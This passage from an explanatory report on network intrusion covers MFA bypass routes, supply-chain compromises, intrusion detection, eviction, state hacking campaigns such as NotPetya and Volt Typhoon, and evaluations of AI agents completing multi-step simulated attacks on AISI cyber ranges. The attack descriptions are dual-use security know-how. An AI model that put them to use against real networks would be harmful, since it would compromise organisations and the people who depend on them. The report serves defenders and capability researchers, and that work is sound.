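Tiering also fails if the company leaves out a system that belongs in the top tier. Many servers are virtual machines that share one physical host, and whoever controls the host controls all of them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders who copied virtual disks from such hosts and took the Active Directory database from the copy. They never logged in to the directory server, so its defences didn't stop them. Mandiant advises companies to disconnect these hosts and their backups from Active Directory, so that a stolen directory account can't open them.

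Network segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks most traffic between them. If the freight company's firewall stopped laptops from contacting the payments server, an intruder could not use a stolen administrator's credential to open that server from a laptop. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to accounts. In their example, Charlie's account opens several machines, including a printer that leads to a data server. Giving him a separate account for the printer prevents an intruder who steals the first account from reaching the data that way. Charlie keeps all his access but has to manage two accounts. Segmentation has to leave open the connections people need for work, and an intruder can use those too.

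A second login check, such as a code from a phone, makes a stolen password useless on its own. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in*, which covers a report from the security company Elastic, describes three ways round it:

- A fake login page passes everything the victim types to the real site. The victim completes both checks, and the attacker takes over the session.
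- The attacker persuades a user to enter a code on Microsoft's real sign-in page, which approves a session that the attacker has started.
- The attacker uses an older login method that doesn't ask for the second check.

A physical security key defeats a fake login page because it responds only to the real site's address. It doesn't help when the user is on the real page, or when malware copies the session token after login.

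Short-lived credentials give an intruder less time to use one to steal another. Suppose each stolen credential leads to a new one every 30 minutes on average. If credentials last two hours, R, the average number of new credentials each stolen one yields, is 4. If they last 15 minutes, R is 0.5 and the spread dies out. An intruder who controls a logged-in computer can usually renew its credentials, so short lifetimes are most useful against one who has copied a token to another machine. Mandiant found that tokens for online services often stay valid even after the user logs out.

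### Keeping out tainted updates

A company can wait a few days before installing new package versions, so that others have time to find tainted ones. In the ChainDrop attack, the tainted keyv release was npm's default for about 100 minutes, so a one-day delay would have avoided it. The same delay would not have stopped the tainted Orion updates, which went unnoticed for almost nine months. Security companies scan new packages whether or not customers install them, so a delay would still help if everyone adopted it. But delays are a poor defence against code that looks harmless until it runs in a chosen victim's network.

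Delaying updates also delays security fixes. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) examined attacks on flaws that had a published working demonstration. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks CrowdStrike observed on such flaws came within 48 hours of the demonstration. A company that delayed every update by a week would have been open to most of them. It could install urgent fixes immediately, but an attacker who can publish a tainted release can also label it an urgent fix.

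SolarWinds now compares separate builds of the same source code. This practice, called verified builds, would have exposed the change to Orion. It would not have stopped ChainDrop, because the attacker changed the source code itself and every rebuild would have included the malicious part. To catch that kind of change, a second person has to read the source code changes before release.

### Noticing a login that is out of place

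Grant Ho and colleagues tested *Hopper* on about 784 million internal logins at the storage company Dropbox from January 2019 to April 2020. The logins came from 634 accounts and connected 2,327 machines. More than 99% were for activities like print jobs and automated file copying. After the researchers removed these, a median of 4,098 logins a day remained.

Unusual logins are too common to be a good warning sign. An alert for every login that connected a user and machines in a new way would have produced more than 24,000 alerts. Hopper identifies the logins that belong to one person's path through the network, then checks for two signs, a switch to someone else's credential and access to a machine that the person's own account can't open. When the records don't show clearly who made a login, Hopper scores how unusual the path is and raises an alert only for the most suspicious paths.

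Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5%, with fewer than nine false alarms a day on average. The best earlier method would have produced nearly eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number of attacks. Professional testers carried out one of the attacks and the researchers simulated the other 326, so the detection rate depends heavily on how realistic the simulations were. An attack counted as detected if Hopper flagged any of its logins, even one late in the intrusion.

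By design, Hopper doesn't cover malware that spreads by itself or movement that leaves no login record. It may also miss an intruder whose first victim already has access to the valuable data, since that intruder never has to switch credentials. The researchers filtered out about 30 approved automated connections, so Hopper would miss an intruder who took over one of those. The records cover only logins between the company's own machines, so they would not show someone using a stolen token directly with an outside cloud service.

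These results come from logins more than six years old. CrowdStrike gives more recent figures for its own detection service, which works on a far larger scale. The service reduces seven trillion events a day to 14 million leads, which automated sorting and human analysts narrow to about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or roughly 100 a day across all customers. The figures show that the filtering is manageable, but they count only what the service found, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. The sorting is also getting harder. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads as people do, and many of those agents are doing legitimate work.

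Decoy accounts avoid much of this sorting. A decoy looks like a real account, but no employee has any reason to use it, so almost any login with it suggests an intrusion. If one in ten of the credentials an intruder finds is a decoy, and the intruder tries them at random, each attempt carries the 10% risk of discovery that Powell assumed, and the chance of an alarm within ten attempts is 65%. A careful intruder will lower that risk by avoiding accounts with no logins. Spies who collect passwords from traffic passing through a router may never come across a decoy, because they see only the accounts that people use.

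### The attacker's clock and the defender's

Security companies time both sides, but they use different cases and start their clocks at different points.

| What the clock measures | Latest figure | Whose cases | What the sample leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection to first login with a stolen credential | 8 minutes (average) | 27 confirmed cases on computers of Elastic's customers | Infections that Elastic did not see or confirm |
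| Breakout time | 29 minutes (average, 2025) | Criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike observed | Spies, and intruders who never reached a second system |
| Dwell time | 14 days (median, 2025) | Intrusions that Mandiant investigated | Intrusions that nobody found, or that victims handled without Mandiant |
| Time to fully fix a flaw that attackers already use | 43 days (median, year to October 2025) | Organisations in Verizon's data | Flaws missing from the US government's list of exploited ones |

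Verizon's wider report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurers. It too leaves out attacks that failed and breaches that nobody detected.

The median dwell time is about 700 times the average breakout time, but this ratio overstates how slow defenders are, partly because breakout time is measured only for intruders who reach a second system. If defenders get better at stopping slow intruders on the first system, the average falls even though no attacker has become faster. This could explain some of the 65% increase in speed that CrowdStrike reports for 2025, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024.

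Dwell time can mislead in the opposite direction. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. A group that breaks in on Monday and demands money on Wednesday produces a dwell time of two days, even if the defenders noticed nothing. A falling median could therefore mean that attackers are finishing sooner. But the latest median rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to spies and North Korean IT workers, who both try to stay hidden for a long time.

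Elastic's eight-minute figure comes from a small sample of one company's customers, and it measures the first use of a stolen credential rather than movement to another machine. Mandiant's 22-second median for handing access to a second group also overstates the attackers' speed, because the second group may not start work at once. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity, giving defenders that long to stop the intrusion on one machine. The second group went on to destroy the victim's backups and deploy ransomware.

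Sometimes even a response within a few minutes would be too slow. CrowdStrike describes a group that took over an employee's account and began stealing data in under five minutes. Such groups can steal data from online services without moving to another system or gaining privileges, so their thefts do not compound, but defenders who watch only for lateral movement would miss them.

### Containing the intruder

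Containment means cutting off compromised machines and accounts so that the intruder can't use them to go further. Defenders need to isolate the computer from the network, disable the account and cancel its open sessions, because a token may still work after the computer that held it has gone offline.

An intruder is easiest to contain while holding only one system, but at that stage the alert often looks minor. Kutscher reports that an earlier compromise was the way in for 30% of the ransomware intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, twice the share in 2024. Often, one group had gained a foothold through an ordinary trick such as a fake browser update, then passed the access to another group. Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

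People alone are often too slow to contain an intruder. If an analyst takes 20 minutes to read an alert and another ten to get permission to isolate the machine, an intruder with an average breakout time has already moved to another one. Software can isolate the machine within seconds, but it will also act on false alarms. If Dropbox had locked one account for each of Hopper's false alarms, it could have locked up to nine a day. At that rate, with 634 accounts, the average user would be locked out about once every ten weeks.

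Automatic lockouts are better reserved for clear signals, such as a login with a decoy account. For weaker signals, the software can ask the user to log in again with both authentication factors. That takes an employee a few seconds, and it stops an intruder who has only a copied token.

Automatic containment doesn't work on devices that have no security software. Many routers, remote-access devices and virtual-machine hosts can't run the monitoring programs that companies install on laptops, and Mandiant finds that intruders increasingly stay on these devices for this reason.

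### Why eviction has to be complete

Reinstalling a computer does not cancel a stolen password, just as rebuilding an Orion server did not cancel a stolen signing key. If the freight company reinstalls all twelve infected computers, an intruder who still has the administrator's password can log in the next morning and take them back.

Changing every password may not be enough either. In Mandiant's cases, intruders exploited badly configured systems that issue certificates, which are credentials based on a cryptographic key instead of a password. This let them create administrator accounts that bypassed both password changes and second login checks. In one of Elastic's cases, the attacker registered a virtual device on the victim's account to keep access to it.

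The odds of finding everything fall quickly as the number of hiding places grows. If an intruder has 20 ways back in and the defenders find each one with 95% probability, the chance that they find all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Missing one foothold during an eviction can let the intruder spread widely again, but limiting access reduces that danger. If R is still 1.5, as in the earlier example, the intruder has a 58% chance of spreading widely from a single foothold. If the company has tightened its access rules in the meantime and pushed R down to 0.5, the same foothold leads on average to one more system.

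Ideally, defenders map everything the intruder holds and then cut it all off at once. Removing one backdoor at a time warns the intruder, who can create new ones while the defenders look for the rest. Defenders also need to lock the intruder out of the place where they store new credentials, which Aqua Security may have failed to do after the first Trivy intrusion. Mapping everything first works well against a spy who has been inside for months. If a ransomware group is about to destroy the backups, defenders should contain it before the map is complete and accept that they will have to search again.

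Defenders often can't fully map an intrusion because their logs don't go back far enough. Intrusions with a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393 days in Mandiant's cases, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. The records for the first ten months of such an intrusion are gone, so nobody can tell which credentials the intruder saw then. The company has to assume the worst and replace far more credentials than the intruder probably stole.

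Backups made after the break-in can also bring the intruder back. Mandiant recommends a separate recovery environment, where staff can clean and check restored systems before reconnecting them. The company has to build this environment in advance, because some attackers lock defenders out of their emergency accounts during the crisis.

### Is friction weakening?

Attackers seem to be getting faster while defenders fall behind on fixing flaws. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the government's list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. But the median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix. If it had 100 the year before and 150 in 2025, it fixed roughly 38 and then 39, so organisations probably fixed about as many as before but could not keep up with the increase.

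Detection has improved by at least one measure. In 2025, organisations found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43%.

How much an attacker gains from speed depends on the kind of defence. If a defence works by giving people time to respond, or by making a credential expire after an hour, an attacker who takes half as long per step gets twice as far in that time. But speed doesn't help an intruder open the payments server from an account without rights to it. A faster attacker can try more routes, but there may be none that work, and each attempt may set off a decoy.

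Friction is weakening where defences rely on a person to respond, but mostly not where they rely on access rules. Many organisations, however, haven't put those rules in place. Verizon found that only 23% of suppliers had fixed every case of missing or faulty multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions remained after almost eight months.

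Some of the time defenders lose is unrelated to the speed of attacks. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that among ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, half had the leak within 95 days of the attack; the other half had it even earlier. This doesn't prove that the attackers used those credentials, but automatically cancelling leaked credentials within a day would have made them useless long before most of these attacks. That would still have been too slow for the intruders in Elastic's 27 cases.

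## Does wide access add up to lasting strategic advantage?

Government hackers can get into hundreds of networks without much benefit to their government. *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* (Harknett and Smeets, 2020) defines strategic advantage as a change in the distribution of economic, military or political power that favours the attacker. By that definition, compromising ten thousand computers gives a country no strategic advantage unless it makes that country stronger or another weaker.

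Scholars disagree about how often wide access adds up to lasting strategic advantage. Sceptics think hacking is usually too slow, too weak or too unreliable to change much. Their opponents reply that a state can run many small operations year after year, and that the combined effect is what matters.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), compares hackers to undercover spies. Both secretly exploit a system that somebody else designed, and discovery usually ends the operation, because the victim can arrest the spy or delete the malware. Maschmeyer argues that the work of understanding such a system and staying hidden in it limits an operation's speed, intensity and control. Speed depends on the time from the start of preparations to the effect. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the compromised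 systems and the effects of tampering with them.

An attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. Hackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Attacking more machines increases the risk that one of the owners will notice. Precise effects require long study and a limit on how far the attack spreads. Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, was intense and carefully calibrated, but it took five years to develop. It still spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, and an antivirus firm in Belarus found it.

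Maschmeyer's theory covers attacks that manipulate, disrupt or damage something, and leaves out spying. An operation that was fast, intense and well controlled would count against it, and so would an attacker who improved all three from one operation to the next. Maschmeyer looked for such cases among five Russian operations against Ukraine, where he thought the attackers had unusually good conditions. Ukrainian industry used Russian technology, for example, and Russian spies had already penetrated Ukrainian institutions. He attributes four of the operations to Sandworm, a group in Russia's military intelligence service. Three of them show the pattern:

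| Operation | Preparation | Reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv power grid, December 2016 | 31 months | One substation, with power for up to about 600,000 households | Full power back within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and organisations in 65 countries | Permanent loss of data, well beyond the target |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | Minor disruption that victims could reverse |

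None of the five operations did well on all three measures, but they are a small sample from one conflict, and in none of them did the attacker increase speed alone. The comparison between NotPetya and BadRabbit is also weaker than it looks. Sandworm seems to have started work on BadRabbit around September 2016, about three months before it started on NotPetya, so a large part of BadRabbit's longer preparation can't have gone into correcting NotPetya's mistakes. The trade-off also holds only if everything else stays equal, and a group that hires better hackers might improve on all three measures.

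In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objects that judging cyber operations to be of limited use ignores several key factors. In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) accepts that states can use hacking in many situations but maintains that it tends to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is.

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay reached a similar view in 2015 by looking at deception. As Harknett and Smeets summarise it, deception is self-limiting, so hacking mostly extends what intelligence services already do. An intruder with a stolen login has to avoid anything that would make the owner check, such as causing a power cut. Defenders can deceive too, for example with decoy accounts. The argument would fail if attackers could repeatedly do serious damage that victims blamed on bad luck.

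The ability to disrupt also decays. It depends on a flaw that lets the attacker in, continued access, and often code written for the target's particular equipment. The owner can remove any of these, sometimes without knowing it, by replacing an old controller. A state that wants to be able to cause a blackout in a future war therefore has to keep rebuilding that ability, which favours states that can pay for it.

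This decay takes time. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that the attacker can reuse a method until the victim detects the attack, finds the flaw and creates a fix. Owners then typically take weeks to install the fix. The decay argument would be wrong if a state could prepare an attack, leave it alone for years and still rely on it to work.

### The case for many small gains

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett make the opposing case, which they call cyber persistence theory. Its first premise is that connected networks keep rivals in constant contact, so they always have something new to exploit. Its second is that a state can take what it wants by exploiting a rival's weakness, without threatening anyone. Reviewing their book *Cyber Persistence Theory*, Ward (2023) quotes them as saying that states have an incentive to seek such gains as long as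 they stay below the level of an armed attack. The argument also needs a third premise, that the gains last long enough to add up.

Harknett and Smeets define a cyber campaign as a series of coordinated operations that together lead to strategic advantage. On this view, scholars who judge one operation at a time will miss the combined effect. Harknett and Smeets cite Michael Warner's argument that covert action used to matter only marginally because states could do little of it, whereas hacking lets them do it continuously and on a large scale.

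Their main case is China. In 2014, Chinese hackers stole almost 22 million records of current and former US government employees, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million people and background checks that mention debts and drug use. Harknett and Smeets suggest that China could combine these with stolen records from a health insurer, an airline and a hotel chain to learn who does secret work and where they travel. An expert told Congress that the personnel files were a "perfect targeting set for follow-on exploitation". Using the files this way would be an example of compounding, but the expert was predicting it and had not seen it happen.

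Theft of military technology shows how hard it is to measure what hackers gain. Lindsay argues that outsiders can watch data leave for Chinese servers but can't readily tell how well China uses it. Mauro Gilli and Andrea Gilli found that China got relatively little from the huge amount of data it stole about the F-35, an American stealth fighter. Harknett and Smeets reply that China still learned how to make its own fighters harder to detect from the front, and that the F-35's maker had to rewrite software and redesign antennas. They also quote an analyst who puts China about 20 years behind the United States in stealth technology but ahead of everyone else. The analyst credits legal purchases and state investment as well as theft, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from hacking.

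In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021) cite the record of the previous 15 years, when hostile operations became more frequent, larger and more sophisticated even though the United States kept trying to deter them. This is good evidence that deterrence failed, but weaker evidence that the attackers gained power, because a state may also try more often when its earlier attempts gained too little.

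The theory would be undermined if states ran campaigns for many years without improving their relative position, or if their gains disappeared whenever victims cleaned up their networks. In practice it is hard to refute, since its supporters can say that a theft will bring an advantage later. According to War on the Rocks, the theory "does not flunk the Ukraine test thus far", because it predicts that cyber warfare proper will be rare. Maschmeyer's theory also predicts that hacking will fall short of expectations in a war, so the war in Ukraine can't be used to choose between the two theories on this point.

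Advantage is also relative, so if both sides gain equally, the balance between them doesn't change. Fischerkeller and Harknett want the United States, too, to keep exploiting its rivals' weaknesses. Their theory already underpins the doctrine of US Cyber Command, where Goldman was a strategist and Ward worked when he reviewed the book.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. In *A new and better quiet option*, Maschmeyer (2023) distinguishes manipulation, erosion and overthrow as strategies of subversion, and finds that hacking can carry out only erosion. Erosion slowly weakens a rival, which is roughly what persistence theorists have in mind. Maschmeyer (2021) expects it to produce only marginal changes, even over a long competition, while persistence theorists expect those changes to matter.

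### NotPetya

NotPetya combined a supply-chain compromise with automatic lateral movement. In spring 2017, Sandworm broke into Intellect Services, the Ukrainian firm behind the popular accounting program M.E.Doc. Ukrainian authorities said the firm had last updated its servers in February 2013. Sandworm first used this access to send out different malware, which infected 134 victims and may have been a test. It then hid NotPetya in an update that went to M.E.Doc's users on 22 June, and activated it on 27 June.

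M.E.Doc's users had the same reason to trust the update as SolarWinds' customers did. From each infected computer, NotPetya spread by itself to others on the network and then destroyed the data. It displayed a ransom demand, but no key existed to restore the files. Harknett and Smeets note that it exploited the same flaw as WannaCry, a worm that had hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide in May. Attackers could still use the flaw a month after WannaCry had made it notorious, which supports the point that a capability can remain useful after its first use.

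The estimate of 500,000 computers comes from one anonymous expert, who based it on what he saw at several large companies. Maschmeyer counts computers and countries rather than organisations, so we can't compare exposed organisations with deep compromises as we could for SolarWinds. The distinction matters less for NotPetya, because the worm did its damage without anyone choosing victims by hand. It also destroyed data on the computers it infected, so Sandworm couldn't keep using them and gave up a great deal of access for a single effect.

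That effect was large. Maschmeyer puts the loss at about 0.5% of Ukraine's GDP in 2017 and accepts that it shifted the balance of power in Russia's favour. He weighs this against the harm to Russia. The worm hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft, the United States imposed sanctions, and American prosecutors later charged six Russian officers. Ukraine did not change course, and its association agreement with the European Union came fully into force that September.

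Maschmeyer concludes that Sandworm had lost control of NotPetya, citing a malware researcher who thought its makers had underestimated how far it would spread. Others have suggested that Russia wanted to warn foreign companies against doing business in Ukraine, in which case some of the damage abroad was intended. About 75% of the targets were in Ukraine, which fits either reading. Even if Russia intended all the damage, Maschmeyer found no lasting political advantage from it.

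He also thought it telling that Sandworm had given up disruptive attacks on Ukraine after BadRabbit and gone back to spying. That observation is no longer a good guide to the group's intentions. According to SoylentNews, the industrial-security company Dragos blames a group that overlaps with Sandworm for attacks on Poland's power grid in December 2025, so Russia evidently still thinks such attacks are worth trying.

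### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that the US government accuses of hiding in critical American networks for years to prepare destructive attacks. In 2023, it had access for ten months to the network that runs equipment at the electricity and water departments of Littleton, Massachusetts. TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure* reports that American officials believe the group was preparing for a possible conflict over Taiwan.

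The intrusions are well documented, but their purpose is inferred, mainly from what the group took. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, said the stolen material was useful only for disruption or destruction, not as intellectual property. His company's customers include the utilities in question, so he has seen more than most outsiders, though he also sells protection against such attacks. The published accounts describe preparation but don't report that the group has caused a blackout.

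In 2025, Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency said that the campaign had "really failed". The group wanted to stay unnoticed until it needed to disrupt something, but investigators had found it, worked out how it used legitimate credentials to stay inside, and taught others to look for it. Because the value of the access depended on secrecy, discovery damaged the plan even where the clean-up was incomplete.

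Later evidence makes it hard to argue that the group as a whole "failed". Dragos reported in February 2026 that Voltzite, its name for a group that closely matches Volt Typhoon, kept breaking into American electricity, oil and gas companies during 2025. Lee said the group had got inside the systems that control industrial processes. A separate group, which attacked newly announced flaws within 48 hours, supplied some of the footholds.

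The group also replaced the network it used to hide its activity. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted a botnet of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon had used to relay its traffic. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) reports that the group had already begun to build a successor and used it more after the takedown. The new network, which researchers at the US telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train, consists of short chains of hijacked devices. The group used many of these devices for one session and then restored them to their original state. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) adds that the group could assemble a new chain in less than two minutes. A seizure that would have crippled a permanent botnet therefore does very little damage to such a network.

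Through Silent Train, Volt Typhoon attacked the systems that companies use to manage whole networks, using at least four flaws still unknown to the makers. One such system, like Orion, can give an intruder broad rights at once. The researchers noted that the group could skip lateral movement and the search for administrators, and left few traces. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims but hasn't said how many were deeply compromised, and its lead researcher warned against treating the findings as a complete count.

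These reports are consistent with defenders having removed Volt Typhoon from every network Walter had in mind while the group was getting into others. The newer accounts show that the group kept its ability to come back, but none shows that a particular foothold from 2023 survived.

The Chinese group Flax Typhoon recovered in a similar way. American authorities took down its botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices in September 2024. Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the company behind the botnet was running another break-in tool in March 2026. The FBI seized that tool's internet addresses in October. The first takedown destroyed equipment but left the company its staff and government contracts.

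### What an eviction takes away

Suppose a group gets into five utilities a month and keeps each foothold for ten months, which is how long the intruders stayed in Littleton. After ten months it holds 50 utilities, and the number stops growing because the group now loses five a month as well. After five years it has entered 300 utilities and still has access to only 50, but if it copied the network diagrams each time, it has diagrams for all 300.

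If defenders cut the group's stay from ten months to two, it can keep access to only ten utilities at a time instead of fifty. It will still end up with 300 sets of diagrams if it can copy each set in under two months. Faster eviction therefore limits sabotage much more than theft.

This is why persistence theory is most convincing when applied to stolen information. The victim can't take back a copy, and a campaign can keep collecting more. How long the information stays useful depends on what it describes. A password is worthless once its owner changes it, and a network diagram goes out of date as the utility replaces equipment. Fingerprints and birthplaces stay the same for life. Designs fall in between because a manufacturer that learns of the theft can change them, though the expense of doing so benefits the thief's side. Returns from any of this information accumulate only if the thief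 has people who can use it.

The sceptics have the better case on disruption. A threat to a power grid lasts only as long as the attacker has access and working code, so the attacker has to keep renewing it. Volt Typhoon seems to have managed that so far, but only by finding new flaws, relays and victims. When a state carries out the threat, it causes one burst of damage and reveals its methods to the victim.

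Information could still make it easier for an evicted group to regain the ability to disrupt. A group that has kept a utility's diagrams knows what to look for when it returns, and its next intrusion may take weeks instead of months. Skill also carries over. Over time, the group expanded Silent Train to include more than 27 classes of device. Retained information and skill are the most plausible way for an attacker's gains to compound despite repeated evictions, although no one has published figures showing that each intrusion takes fewer resources than the last.

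But defenders also learn. Sandworm spent a year longer preparing its 2016 attack on the Ukrainian grid than its 2015 attack, and wrote malware that could in theory damage equipment permanently. But it sent some of the commands to the wrong addresses, and the grid company, which had been through the first attack, switched to manual control and restored power faster than in 2015.

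## How far do AI agents get in tests of multi-step intrusion?

Intrusions like SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon took skilled operators. An AI agent that could do their job would let an attacker work in more networks at once. Researchers use cyber ranges to test how close agents are to doing this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes these ranges as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real systems. Researchers give the agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data.

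### Thirty-two steps in a row

A security puzzle usually tests one skill. An intrusion takes many steps, and a failure at one of them can block all the rest. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and an agent succeeds at each with 95% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it completes all of them is

0.95³² ≈ 19%

If the agent can retry each failed step once, its chance of success at each step rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and its chance of completing all 32 steps rises to about 92%. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again can therefore do far better than you would expect from its success rate on single steps.

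Retrying works only if the first failure was bad luck. An agent that doesn't know how to do a step will probably fail at it again, and in a real network each failed attempt might set off an alarm.

### The state of the art in 2025

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 purpose-built networks of 22 to 50 machines each. One copied the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, where intruders found credentials on a web server and used them to enter databases. An agent succeeded if it captured at least one of the network's valuable machines or sets of data.

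The best existing system, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its own commands, succeeded in only 3 of the 40 networks. The agents wasted effort on irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong, and lost track of their work as the record of earlier commands and results grew. Depending on the model, they carried out 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks correctly.

The researchers then had the model choose only the next task, such as taking over a particular server, while specialised programs carried it out. Other software kept track of the network and what the agent had gained so far. With this help, the same model succeeded in 37 networks. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Smaller models also succeeded in most networks, so the earlier agents seem to have failed mainly at carrying out steps rather than choosing them.

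Singer and colleagues concluded that leading models were largely unable to attack such networks without this extra software, but AISI's 2026 results show that this conclusion is out of date. Their other finding still matters because it means an agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it. They also tested only known weaknesses, whereas some later agents have had to find their own way in.

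### The Last Ones

AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from the first look around the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether the agent could get a foothold.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18.

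Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so AISI expects that a larger budget would have produced better results. Some attempts may have failed only because the agent ran out of tokens.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's earlier result as 2 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview, because a model that finishes 45% of the time would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 27% of the time and six or more about 26%.

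AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, is better evidence that the newer version had improved. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete it and got stuck in the sections with ordinary office systems, so the result was a poor measure of its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Even a real increase in completed attempts can come from a small improvement at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent got one try at each, it would have to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six in ten. In practice the steps differ and agents can retry. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles in April. If every step of The Last Ones had been that hard and allowed only one try, the model would have finished about once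 in 24,000 attempts.

### Ranges with less help and more obstacles

Other tests from mid-2026 gave less impressive results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents could exploit real weaknesses in websites and move through simulated company networks, but that their results varied greatly between attempts. The agents missed less obvious ways in and struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in.

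*RangeFactory* (2026) describes a larger set of tests, with 287 chains of attack steps, each placed in four different networks. The researchers varied how much they told the agent. Agents given a plan of the network did only slightly better than agents given just the starting address and the goal. They did much better when they were also told which services to attack, which known flaws those services had and which credentials they would need. Even then, the best model failed nearly half of the tests.

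Adding more machines around the route to the target had only a moderate effect on agents' success, though they put much more effort into exploring. A network's size is therefore a weak defence by itself. It slows the agent down, which helps the defender only if the agent runs out of time or somebody notices the search.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate directories for the corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on the machines. The designers did not build in a route to the target. The agent started without credentials and had to gain control of the research network's main administrator account.

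Two OpenAI models solved the range, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of attempts for each. AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Range | Reported | Model | Attempts finished |
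|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
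| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of 12 don't prove that a model always succeeds, since its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%. But GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and the difference between the two is too large to be luck.

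AISI reported that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they had learned on different systems. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Singer and colleagues' agents, by contrast, had struggled to type the right commands.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, an attacker could try all 18,000 organisations that downloaded the tainted Orion updates for about $3 million, assuming that a real network takes as much work as the simulated one and that none of the organisations raises the alarm. Still, labour would no longer be the main obstacle to attacking that many organisations.

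A set-up error made the test easier than AISI had intended by letting the agents reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI also had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects the credentials in a computer's memory, because it didn't work well in the simulation. That made the test easier than a real attack, in which Credential Guard can block one of the usual ways of using one stolen login to get another.

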